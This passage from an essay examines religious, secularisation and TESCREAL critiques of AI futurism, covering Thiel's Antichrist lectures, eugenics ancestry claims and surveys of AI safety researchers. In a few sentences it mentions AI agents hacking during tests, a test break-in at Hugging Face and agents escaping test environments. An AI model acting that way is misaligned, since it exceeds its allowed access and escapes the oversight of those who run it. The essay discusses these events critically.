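The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, poses a more radical challenge. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints traditionally teaches that people can become like God, and one of its early presidents, Lorenzo Snow, wrote that God was once as man is now. The church also holds that spirit is a finer kind of matter. These beliefs allow the association to regard science as one of the ways God intends people to reach immortality, though the church itself has not adopted this view. The commission's contrast between deification and self-deification assumes an absolute gap between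 creator and creature, so someone who denies that gap can see learning to become godlike as obedience to God.

### Protestant, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist arguments

Protestant critics tend to emphasize sin more. The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters argues that transhumanists expect greater intelligence to solve problems that come from the human will, and that more intelligent people could sin on a larger scale. The second claim resembles Vinge's fear about amplified humans, and the history of clever tyrants supports it.

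In 2019, a group of American evangelicals organised by the Southern Baptists signed a statement of principles on AI. They accepted that AI will far surpass many human abilities, but said they did not fear the future because nothing people create can thwart God's plan or supplant humanity. If that is true, the worst outcome feared by those who see AI as a control problem can't happen. But this belief would be a poor basis for policy, because believers have lived through plagues and wars that the same God permitted.

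In a story from the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust. The story doesn't condemn Rava for creating the man. Later Jewish versions tell of a golem, a clay servant that in some of them becomes dangerous because it does what it is told.

Norbert Wiener, who came from a Jewish family but was not religious, used these stories in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He first asked whether a creator can play a real game against his creature. If God is all-powerful, his contest with Satan over Job can't be a real one. But Arthur Samuel had written a program that learned to beat him at draughts, so a limited creator can play a real game and lose. Wiener also retold the story of the monkey's paw, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. The paw grants exactly what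 they asked for, and Wiener had long worried that machines might likewise pursue the purposes they were given rather than the ones people intended.

Wiener differs from the Vatican on what the sin is. He was less troubled by people who want too much power than by those he called gadget worshippers, who hope a machine will make hard decisions so that nobody has to answer for them. He compared this to sorcery. His argument makes failure to control AI a moral fault as well as a technical one, and it applies even if the machine works.

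Joseph Soloveitchik, an Orthodox rabbi, held technology in higher regard. In "The Lonely Man of Faith" (1965) he read the two creation stories in Genesis as portraits of two sides of every person. The first Adam is told to fill the earth and subdue it, so he is obeying God when he builds aircraft or conquers disease. The second looks for company and God, and has to accept defeat. Soloveitchik thought people need both sides, and worried that modern people recognise only the first. A religious person might work all day on curing old age and still say evening prayers, and this account explains that better than the charge of presumption does.

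Muslim scholars often discuss enhancement through a verse in the Qur'an (4:119) in which Satan vows to make people alter God's creation. Most of them allow medical treatment, so they too have to distinguish healing from alteration. One saying attributed to Muhammad urges believers to seek treatment because God has made a remedy for every disease except old age. If the saying is a prediction, ageing can't be cured, though people could still treat the diseases that come with it. The Qur'an also says that Noah spent 950 years among his people, so a long life is evidently not sinful in itself. But it warns (2:96) that people who would like to live for a thousand years would not escape punishment by doing so.

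Buddhists have the least reason to defend human nature, since they deny that anyone has a fixed self. Their traditional cosmology includes gods who live in pleasure for immense ages, then die and are reborn somewhere worse. Comfort makes these gods complacent, while humans suffer enough to look for a way out and have enough ease to find it. A Buddhist could therefore see Bostrom's utopia as another such heaven, pleasant but temporary. Buddhists also teach that craving causes suffering, including the craving to go on existing, which a longer life would strengthen.

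Buddhism, however, aims to end suffering and doesn't value it for its own sake. James Hughes, a Buddhist sociologist who founded IEET with Bostrom, argues that drugs and brain devices might help people become calmer and more compassionate. If they worked as well as years of meditation, a Buddhist would need some further reason to object. One possible reason is that someone who gets compassion from a device may never learn how craving works, and could relapse when the device stops working.

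### Thiel on the Antichrist

Schneider (2026), in *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, argues that a central purpose of the encyclical is to counter the secular apocalypses of AI culture. The investor Peter Thiel, a Protestant, offers a religious apocalypse. He wrote in *First Things* in 2015 that Judaism and Christianity teach people to expect the mastery of chaos and nature. In 2025 he began lecturing on what stands in the way of that mastery.

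In September and October 2025, Peter Thiel gave four lectures at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christians expect before the end of the world. Tickets cost $200 and phones were banned, according to Michaelson's *Peter Thiel’s Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*. Recordings leaked, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found the lectures surprisingly libertarian. Thiel repeated the series near the Vatican in March 2026 and has written two essays on the subject with Sam Wolfe for First Things.

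The forum post *EA as Antichrist* and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describe reasoning that runs roughly as follows:

1. The Antichrist will promise peace and safety, and will create a stagnant world state.
2. Fear of catastrophe, from AI, nuclear war or a changing climate, gives people a reason to accept such a state.
3. AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation.
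4. Those who call for worldwide limits on AI are therefore helping the Antichrist, whether they know it or not.

Thiel calls such people "legionnaires of the Antichrist", and his examples include Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He once gave money to Yudkowsky's institute.

Much of this argument doesn't depend on the Bible, and Bostrom has a similar fear about a strict worldwide ban on AI. But the fourth step doesn't follow from the first three alone. Governments have banned biological weapons and phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer without setting up a world state. A ban on superintelligence would need much more intrusive inspection than either, so the fear of a world state is reasonable, but that outcome is far from certain.

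The argument also leaves out how a tyrant could use superintelligence. If the first superintelligence might give its owner a decisive advantage, building one could be the quickest way to a world state, and someone who dreaded the Antichrist could support a halt for that reason. Thiel and Wolfe partly see this. According to Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon* (2026), they think technology might give the Antichrist almost supernatural powers, but also that in the right hands it could keep moving too fast for him to seize.

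### The theologians' replies

Farrow, a Catholic theologian, first objects to the choice Thiel and Wolfe present between the Antichrist and Armageddon, the final battle. In the Bible the two belong together, because the Antichrist brings about the battle and meets his end in it. Farrow also denies that technology can either summon or restrain the Antichrist. Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians mentions a *katechon*, or restrainer, who holds back lawlessness for a time, and Farrow thinks Thiel has cast the technology entrepreneur in that role. He answers that the lust for power is what needs restraining. He also asks why Thiel and Wolfe show so little interest in Christ, given their interest in the Antichrist.

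Thiel learned about the *katechon* largely through the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, who introduced him to the work of Carl Schmitt, a jurist who joined the Nazis. WIRED's *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* reports that Palaver, a lifelong peace activist, had written about Schmitt's apocalyptic theories to destroy them.

Thiel also relies on a story the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov published in 1900. Its Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian who brings world peace and offers each Christian church what it most wants, which suits Thiel's purpose. But Lichtenberg points out that the Antichrist is beaten when an old monk asks him what he believes about Christ and he can't answer. Faster invention plays no part in his defeat. His chief assistant is a magician who has mastered modern science and calls down fire from the sky, so the story presents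 technical wonders as at least as suspect as peace conferences.

Pope Benedict XVI is an even less suitable ally for Thiel. Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) gives Thiel's account of a 1988 New York lecture, which the future pope opened by recalling that Solovyov's Antichrist had a doctorate in theology from Tübingen. The lecture was about how scholars read the Bible. As pope, Benedict called in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009) for "a true world political authority", which is close to what Thiel tells Christians to fear.

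Other replies have been blunter. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised the Vatican on technology, considers Thiel a heretic, according to Patheos' *Peter Thiel's Political & Theological Vision* (2026). The National Catholic Reporter reports that the Catholic universities first linked to the Rome lectures denied any official part in them. Daniel Rober, who chairs Catholic studies at Sacred Heart University, told the newspaper that Thiel's ideas come across as scapegoating the left to help right-wing authoritarians.

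Lichtenberg adds that Thiel's Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate his investments. Thiel's financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it, since a person can profit from a true belief. Lichtenberg's more serious complaint is that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. Christians have also called living people the Antichrist before, including Peter the Great and Mussolini, and the expected end of the world did not follow.

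At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June 2026, Thiel said that Leo was in effect working for the Chinese communists. He reasoned that the encyclical might slow American AI companies while leaders in Beijing ignored it. The audience laughed, but one-sided restraint is a real problem for anyone who wants to slow AI down. Thiel has also ruled out the usual solution, an agreement that binds both countries, because he expects the Antichrist to use worldwide agreements.

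## The claim that AI futurism descends from religion and eugenics

Thiel is open about the religion in his forecasts. Other critics find religion in the forecasts of nonreligious people, and some trace those forecasts to eugenics, the movement that tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. In both critiques, the critics show where an idea came from, point out how much it still resembles its source, and conclude that something is wrong with it.

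That conclusion may concern the idea's origin, its social function or its truth, and each of these needs different evidence.

| Claim | Religious version | Eugenic version | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Hopes for superintelligence grew out of Christian hopes | Transhumanism grew out of eugenics | Records of who read, taught or worked with whom |
| Social function | The forecasts bring their authors money and followers | The forecasts keep power with a privileged few | Comparisons of funding, attention and laws with and without the forecasts |
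| Truth | No such machine is coming | Nobody can make such a machine safe | Evidence about machines |

### Noble and Geraci on technology as religion

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble dated the union of religion and technology to the ninth century. Earlier Christians had mostly thought that crafts eased life in a fallen world but had no bearing on salvation. The philosopher John Scotus Eriugena argued that the mechanical arts were part of the likeness to God that Adam had before the Fall, so people who developed them could recover something Adam had lost. Noble traced this idea from medieval monks through Francis Bacon and the Freemasons to the makers of nuclear weapons, spacecraft and AI. He thought engineers who seek transcendence tend to neglect people's ordinary needs.

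Noble's evidence is good where the people he studied expressed religious motives themselves. Bacon, for example, wrote that the arts and sciences could repair part of the damage done by the Fall. But nearly everyone in Europe was a Christian for most of this period, so a historian could find plenty of religious motives among lawyers or bakers too. To show that religion drove technology in particular, Noble would have needed to compare Europe with places such as China, where people invented a great deal without the influence of Christian thinkers like Eriugena.

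Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a narrower comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found the same features in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil as in ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The last column below applies those features to the campaign against smallpox, a comparison Geraci did not make.

| Feature | Book of Revelation | Moravec and Kurzweil | Smallpox campaign |
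|---|---|---|---|
| A corrupt present | Satan and a persecuting empire | Bodies that decay and brains that think slowly | A virus that kills about two million people a year |
| A coming break | Christ returns | Machines overtake human intelligence | Health workers stop the last chain of infection |
| A new world | A new heaven and a new earth | Intelligence spreads through the universe | A world without smallpox |
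| New bodies | The dead rise | Minds move into machines | Vaccinated people resist the virus |

The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. The features fit at least this one forecast that came true, so finding them in a forecast doesn't show that it is false. Geraci could fairly answer that they fit the smallpox forecast more loosely, since nobody expected vaccination to end death or transform the cosmos. But those larger promises are doubtful because of what people know about biology and computing, and a critic can explain this without comparing them to the Book of Revelation.

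Geraci himself was more interested in the books' social function. He argued that their promise of salvation raised the prestige of their authors' fields, robotics and AI, and helped to attract funding. His comparison fits the enhancement view better than the control view. Ancient apocalypses consoled believers by assuring them of victory, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die unless people change course.

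Later critics have used the comparison to religion more aggressively. Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, calls the hope for superintelligence faith-based and quasi-theological. He adds that champions of AI have always been wrong when they predicted its imminent arrival, and that faster chips are no more likely to produce a superintelligence than a growing pile of abacuses. This objection is about whether the predictions are true, and it has held up less well than the comparison to religion. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but faster chips have helped to produce programs that write software and break into companies' computers.

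Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, repeats an old joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks". He also doubts that technology companies would share the singularity's benefits, given how they behave now. This doubt is more useful than the joke because people can check it against what companies charge and whom they serve.

### Löwith and Blumenberg on secularised hope

Two German philosophers had already argued about what this kind of ancestry proves. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith held that belief in progress is Christian hope in a secular form. He thought the ancient Greeks mostly saw events as moving in cycles, while Jews and Christians came to see history as one story with a fulfilment at the end. Modern believers in progress still expected that fulfilment, but through human effort instead of God. Löwith read Marx this way, with the working class as the chosen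 people and communism as a kingdom of God without God. He thought believers in progress had kept the Christian hope after giving up the faith that justified it.

Hans Blumenberg argued in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that a historian who calls a modern idea a secularised Christian one has to identify some content that Christians had first and show that it passed to modern thinkers, because a likeness alone doesn't prove descent. He thought the idea of progress failed this test. Christians expected God to end history from outside, but believers in progress expect things to improve through what people are already doing. The idea of progress also had sources of its own, such as astronomy. Astronomers needed records from many generations of observers, so they had good reason to think that later people would know more.

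Blumenberg argued that the two look alike because both answer the same question. Christians had taught people to ask what history as a whole is for. When fewer people believed the Christian answer, the question remained, and modern thinkers stretched their modest idea of progress to answer it. He called this "reoccupation" because a new idea takes over the position an old one has left.

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion shows the difference between the two accounts. Its conclusion resembles an apocalypse, but Good derives the sudden break from machines that design better machines, and none of his premises comes from scripture. By Blumenberg's test, his argument is not secularised theology, and people have to judge it as a claim about machines.

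The promises that others have built on the argument look more like a reoccupation. When Kurzweil or Bostrom's letter writer promises an end to death and suffering, he takes up questions that priests used to answer, and expertise in computing gives nobody special authority on them. Someone could therefore accept everything that engineers say about the machines and still be wary of these promises.

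Löwith's account does fit some of the movement's forerunners. Nikolai Fyodorov, a devout Russian Orthodox librarian of the nineteenth century, taught that people have a duty to resurrect all their ancestors by scientific means, and Teilhard identified the goal of evolution with Christ. Both men stated the religious content of their ideas explicitly, so readers don't have to infer it from a resemblance.

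### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru and Torres make the case about eugenics in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to the movement. TESCREAL stands for seven ideologies that they regard as one interconnected group. The table gives some well-known links of the kind they rely on.

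| Ideology | Main idea | A link to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People may and should use technology to overcome biological limits | Huxley, who popularised the word, was president of the British Eugenics Society |
| Extropianism | People should expand and transform themselves without limit | Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote on its mailing list |
| Singularitarianism | Greater-than-human intelligence will soon transform the world | Yudkowsky's institute hosted the Singularity Summits |
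| Cosmism, in its modern form | Humans and machine minds should merge and spread through space | Its main advocate, Ben Goertzel, was director of research at the institute |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide much better | Yudkowsky founded its main forum, LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good | Its Oxford founders shared offices with Bostrom's institute |
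| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future matter enormously | Its defenders draw on Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" |

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves, as Jaiswal (2025) explains in a summary of their paper. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to change who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvement within one generation. Its supporters say that it has nothing to do with the prejudices of the first, and Gebru and Torres doubt them. They argue roughly as follows:

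1. Eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other six ideologies are closely connected to it.
2. The old prejudices survive in these communities. Gebru and Torres cite offensive statements by leading members, support for the political scientist Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence they consider racist, and a preoccupation with IQ.
3. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have given them tens of billions of dollars, and this has driven the race to build AGI.
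4. AGI has no defined use, so nobody can test it properly for safety, and the harm from the attempt falls mostly on marginalised people.
5. Researchers should therefore build systems with a clear and limited purpose.

They acknowledge that many people working on AGI do not hold these views and may not know how close they are to people who do.

The fourth step rests on ordinary engineering. A bridge designer knows what load the bridge has to carry and can test for that, but nobody can write such a specification for a system that is supposed to do everything. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out that the builders don't even agree on what they are building. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which gives a tester little to test for.

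Testers can still look for particular dangers in a general system, as OpenAI did when it tested its agents for hacking ability. But a good result would not show how the system behaves in uses that nobody has thought of, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows that even the test can go wrong. The engineering argument is therefore strong, but it does not depend on any link to Galton. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a related argument from scientific method, that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to say why a goal is worthwhile or who should choose it. Suleyman, who runs an AI business and talks willingly about superintelligence, also wants systems that work on particular problems.

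### Whether the seven ideologies are one movement

James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied to Gebru and Torres in a 2023 essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They accept that these philosophies have flaws, but they argue that the TESCREAL label lumps together people whose principles conflict, treats them as the tool of a Silicon Valley elite, and excuses lazy scholarship. Hughes, for example, is a transhumanist who wants the state to make enhancement available to everyone, while many Extropians wanted as little government as possible. Both men want a left-wing futurism, and they were still making their case on the podcast Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025).

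Transhumanism's forerunners also disagreed about politics. J. D. Bernal, one of the earliest, was a communist. Tracing transhumanism to Marxism through him would be about as easy as tracing it to eugenics through Huxley, and equally selective.

Calling this account a "conspiracy theory" is too strong, because Gebru and Torres mostly describe public organisations and friendships, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky fit most of the seven labels. The links also mattered to the industry. The founders of DeepMind approached Thiel for money at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing funder of work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round. This is good evidence that the bundle helped to start the race, but weaker evidence that it drives the race now, when companies such as Microsoft and Meta have ordinary commercial reasons to take part.

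Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* accepts more of the grouping than Hughes and Sennesh do. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that descendants of humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to American politics, where a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech, and would be right to find that important. But sharing the assumptions behind a debate doesn't mean sharing a creed, and an effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist.

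Torres also fears what believers might do. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres concedes that nobody in these groups was calling for pre-emptive violence or mass surveillance in 2021, but says that by 2023 the worry was no longer hypothetical. One of Torres's examples is Yudkowsky's support for a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries building dangerous AI. Brennan answers that governments have always weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers, and that the moratorium Torres wants would also need enforcement.

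That is a fair reply about enforcement, but Brennan goes too far in saying that the dispute between Torres and longtermists is about facts and hardly involves philosophy. The dispute also depends on the philosophical question of whose lives count. In Bostrom's two calculations, the same estimate of risk can justify a wait of ten years or of millions, depending on the answer.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own language about false paradises to Christian arguments of the early and middle twentieth century over whether believers could build God's kingdom on earth. If a religious origin were enough to discredit a view, it would discredit Gebru and Torres's view as well. The philosopher Seth Lazar objected less combatively in May 2026, calling the term TESCREAL "highly polemical" and saying that it leaves out many other strands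 in the history of AI.

### What a eugenic ancestry would prove

Galton introduced correlation and regression partly to study heredity, and Karl Pearson, another eugenicist, developed them. Researchers now use these methods to show that an algorithm discriminates against Black patients or defendants. Few people would reject those results on the grounds that eugenicists developed the methods, since anyone can check the mathematics.

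A belief's origin counts against it if people would hold the belief whether or not it were true. If a man is sure that a horse will win because he dreamed it, the dream is a good reason to ignore his advice. The dream matters much less if he also has the horse's times from its last ten races. Most arguments about superintelligence are like the race times, because readers can examine their premises. The origin may matter more when a writer has only a general confidence that more intelligence makes everything better.

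To assess the moral charge, it is more useful to ask what was wrong with eugenics and look for the same faults today. American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people. Eugenicists also relied on bad genetics and ranked whole peoples by worth. Building a chatbot does not interfere with anyone's right to have children, so the charge of coercion applies poorly to AI. It could apply to embryo selection if governments or insurers pressured parents.

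Ranking people by intelligence is a more serious matter, because "intelligence" is a word of praise as well as a description, and people have used tests of it to justify treating others badly. In 2023 a racist email about intelligence that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s became public, and he apologised for it. Torres had long seen longtermism as connected to eugenics and was not surprised by the email, according to Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. The email is direct evidence of what one influential man wrote when he was young. Finding out how common such attitudes are would require a survey comparing these communities with, say, other computer scientists.

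The charge fits some of these ideas better than others. Eugenicists usually assumed that cleverer people were better people and deserved more influence. Sutton comes close to this when he expects the most intelligent agents to inherit the world and advises people to prepare for it gladly. The control view assumes, by contrast, that a very intelligent agent may have worthless goals, so people who hold it have no reason to think that intelligence gives anyone a right to rule.

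### Studies of the AI safety community

The closest study of these people is "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), published in the same issue of First Monday as Gebru and Torres's paper. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk have merged into one community that both produces knowledge and recruits members. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and cash-prize competitions. A student might find the forum, get career advice from a member, win a prize judged by another member, and then take a job funded by a sympathetic donor.

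This is good evidence about social function, and it gives outsiders a reason to be cautious. If the same people set the questions, judge the answers and hand out the jobs, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. But many academic fields recruit in a similar way, and a belief may still be true even if a group selects its members for holding it. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community produces its claims, so the claims themselves have to be tested separately.

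Surveys of effective altruists do not suggest a reactionary movement. In a 2022 Rethink Priorities survey, about three quarters of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left and only about 3% on the right. About three quarters were also white, which gives some support to critics who say that a narrow group is speaking for humanity. However, not all effective altruists work on AI, and many care mainly about poverty or animals.

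Fear of AI seems to extend beyond the AI safety community. For "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied, and Grace belongs to the AI safety community, but most of her respondents presumably don't.

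Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, "Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?" (2025), is small but bears more directly on the question of ancestry. In it, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea in Bostrom's argument. Many of the experts must therefore have become concerned without learning the community's theory. The least concerned also knew the least about such ideas, which could mean that the arguments persuade people or that worried people read them.

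None of these surveys shows that the danger is real. To establish whether it is, critics and believers have to argue about the technology itself. Adam Becker, a journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, does some of this in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He calls the faith of technology billionaires an ideology of salvation, but he also argues that exponential trends always end and that Mars is a terrible place to live. Those two objections are factual claims, so they can settle more than the comparison with religion can.

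### Whether talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms

O'Sullivan makes the claim about social function most fully in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for Noema magazine. He thinks that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are the ones building it, and that their warnings make them look indispensable, justify enormous investments, and turn questions about power into technical puzzles that only experts can discuss. He also thinks that when executives say AGI is inevitable, they mean that nobody may stop them.

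Meanwhile, he argues, real people get less attention. His examples include warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements, moderators who watch videos of abuse for low pay, and residents of a largely Black neighbourhood in Memphis who breathe pollution from Musk's AI company. He also cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights and labour but applied its strictest duties to very large models, and a British government task force that concentrated on extreme risks.

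The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also blames governments, describing the United States under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of the race. Yet Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending both its requirements for large models and its civil rights provisions. In that case, both kinds of protection were removed for the same reason, the wish for less regulation.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge of distraction in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harms or as a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe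 throughout.

This is strong evidence about the public's worries in the short term. But O'Sullivan is mostly concerned with money, careers and officials' time, which may work differently, because a grant for alignment research can't also pay for research on warehouse software. Testing that part of his claim would require finding out whether alignment funding would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. Much of it comes from donors who became interested in AI because they feared extinction, so it might have gone to preventing pandemics instead.

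The claim that the warnings serve AI companies also fits some cases better than others. Talk of a godlike machine surely helps a company raise money. But Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that would ruin these companies, and Amodei has asked for government power over his own industry. O'Sullivan could answer that large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. That suspicion is reasonable, and people can check it by watching whether the companies support a particular law when it would hurt their business.

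O'Sullivan's main example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that companies talk about saving humanity until it conflicts with profit. The outcome supports him, but the attempt fits his theory poorly, because some of the board members who acted against Altman were closely tied to effective altruism. If talk of superintelligence always served the company, they would have had no reason to risk its future.

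He grants that the theorists clarified questions about control and long-term risk. He would like workers to help decide how algorithms manage them, and he points to Māori and First Nations organisations that already govern data collectively. He also suggests that developers could be required to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Many people who fear extinction also want those last two measures. A public inspector with the right to examine a company's systems could check whether its software dismisses workers unfairly and whether its agents can escape a test environment.
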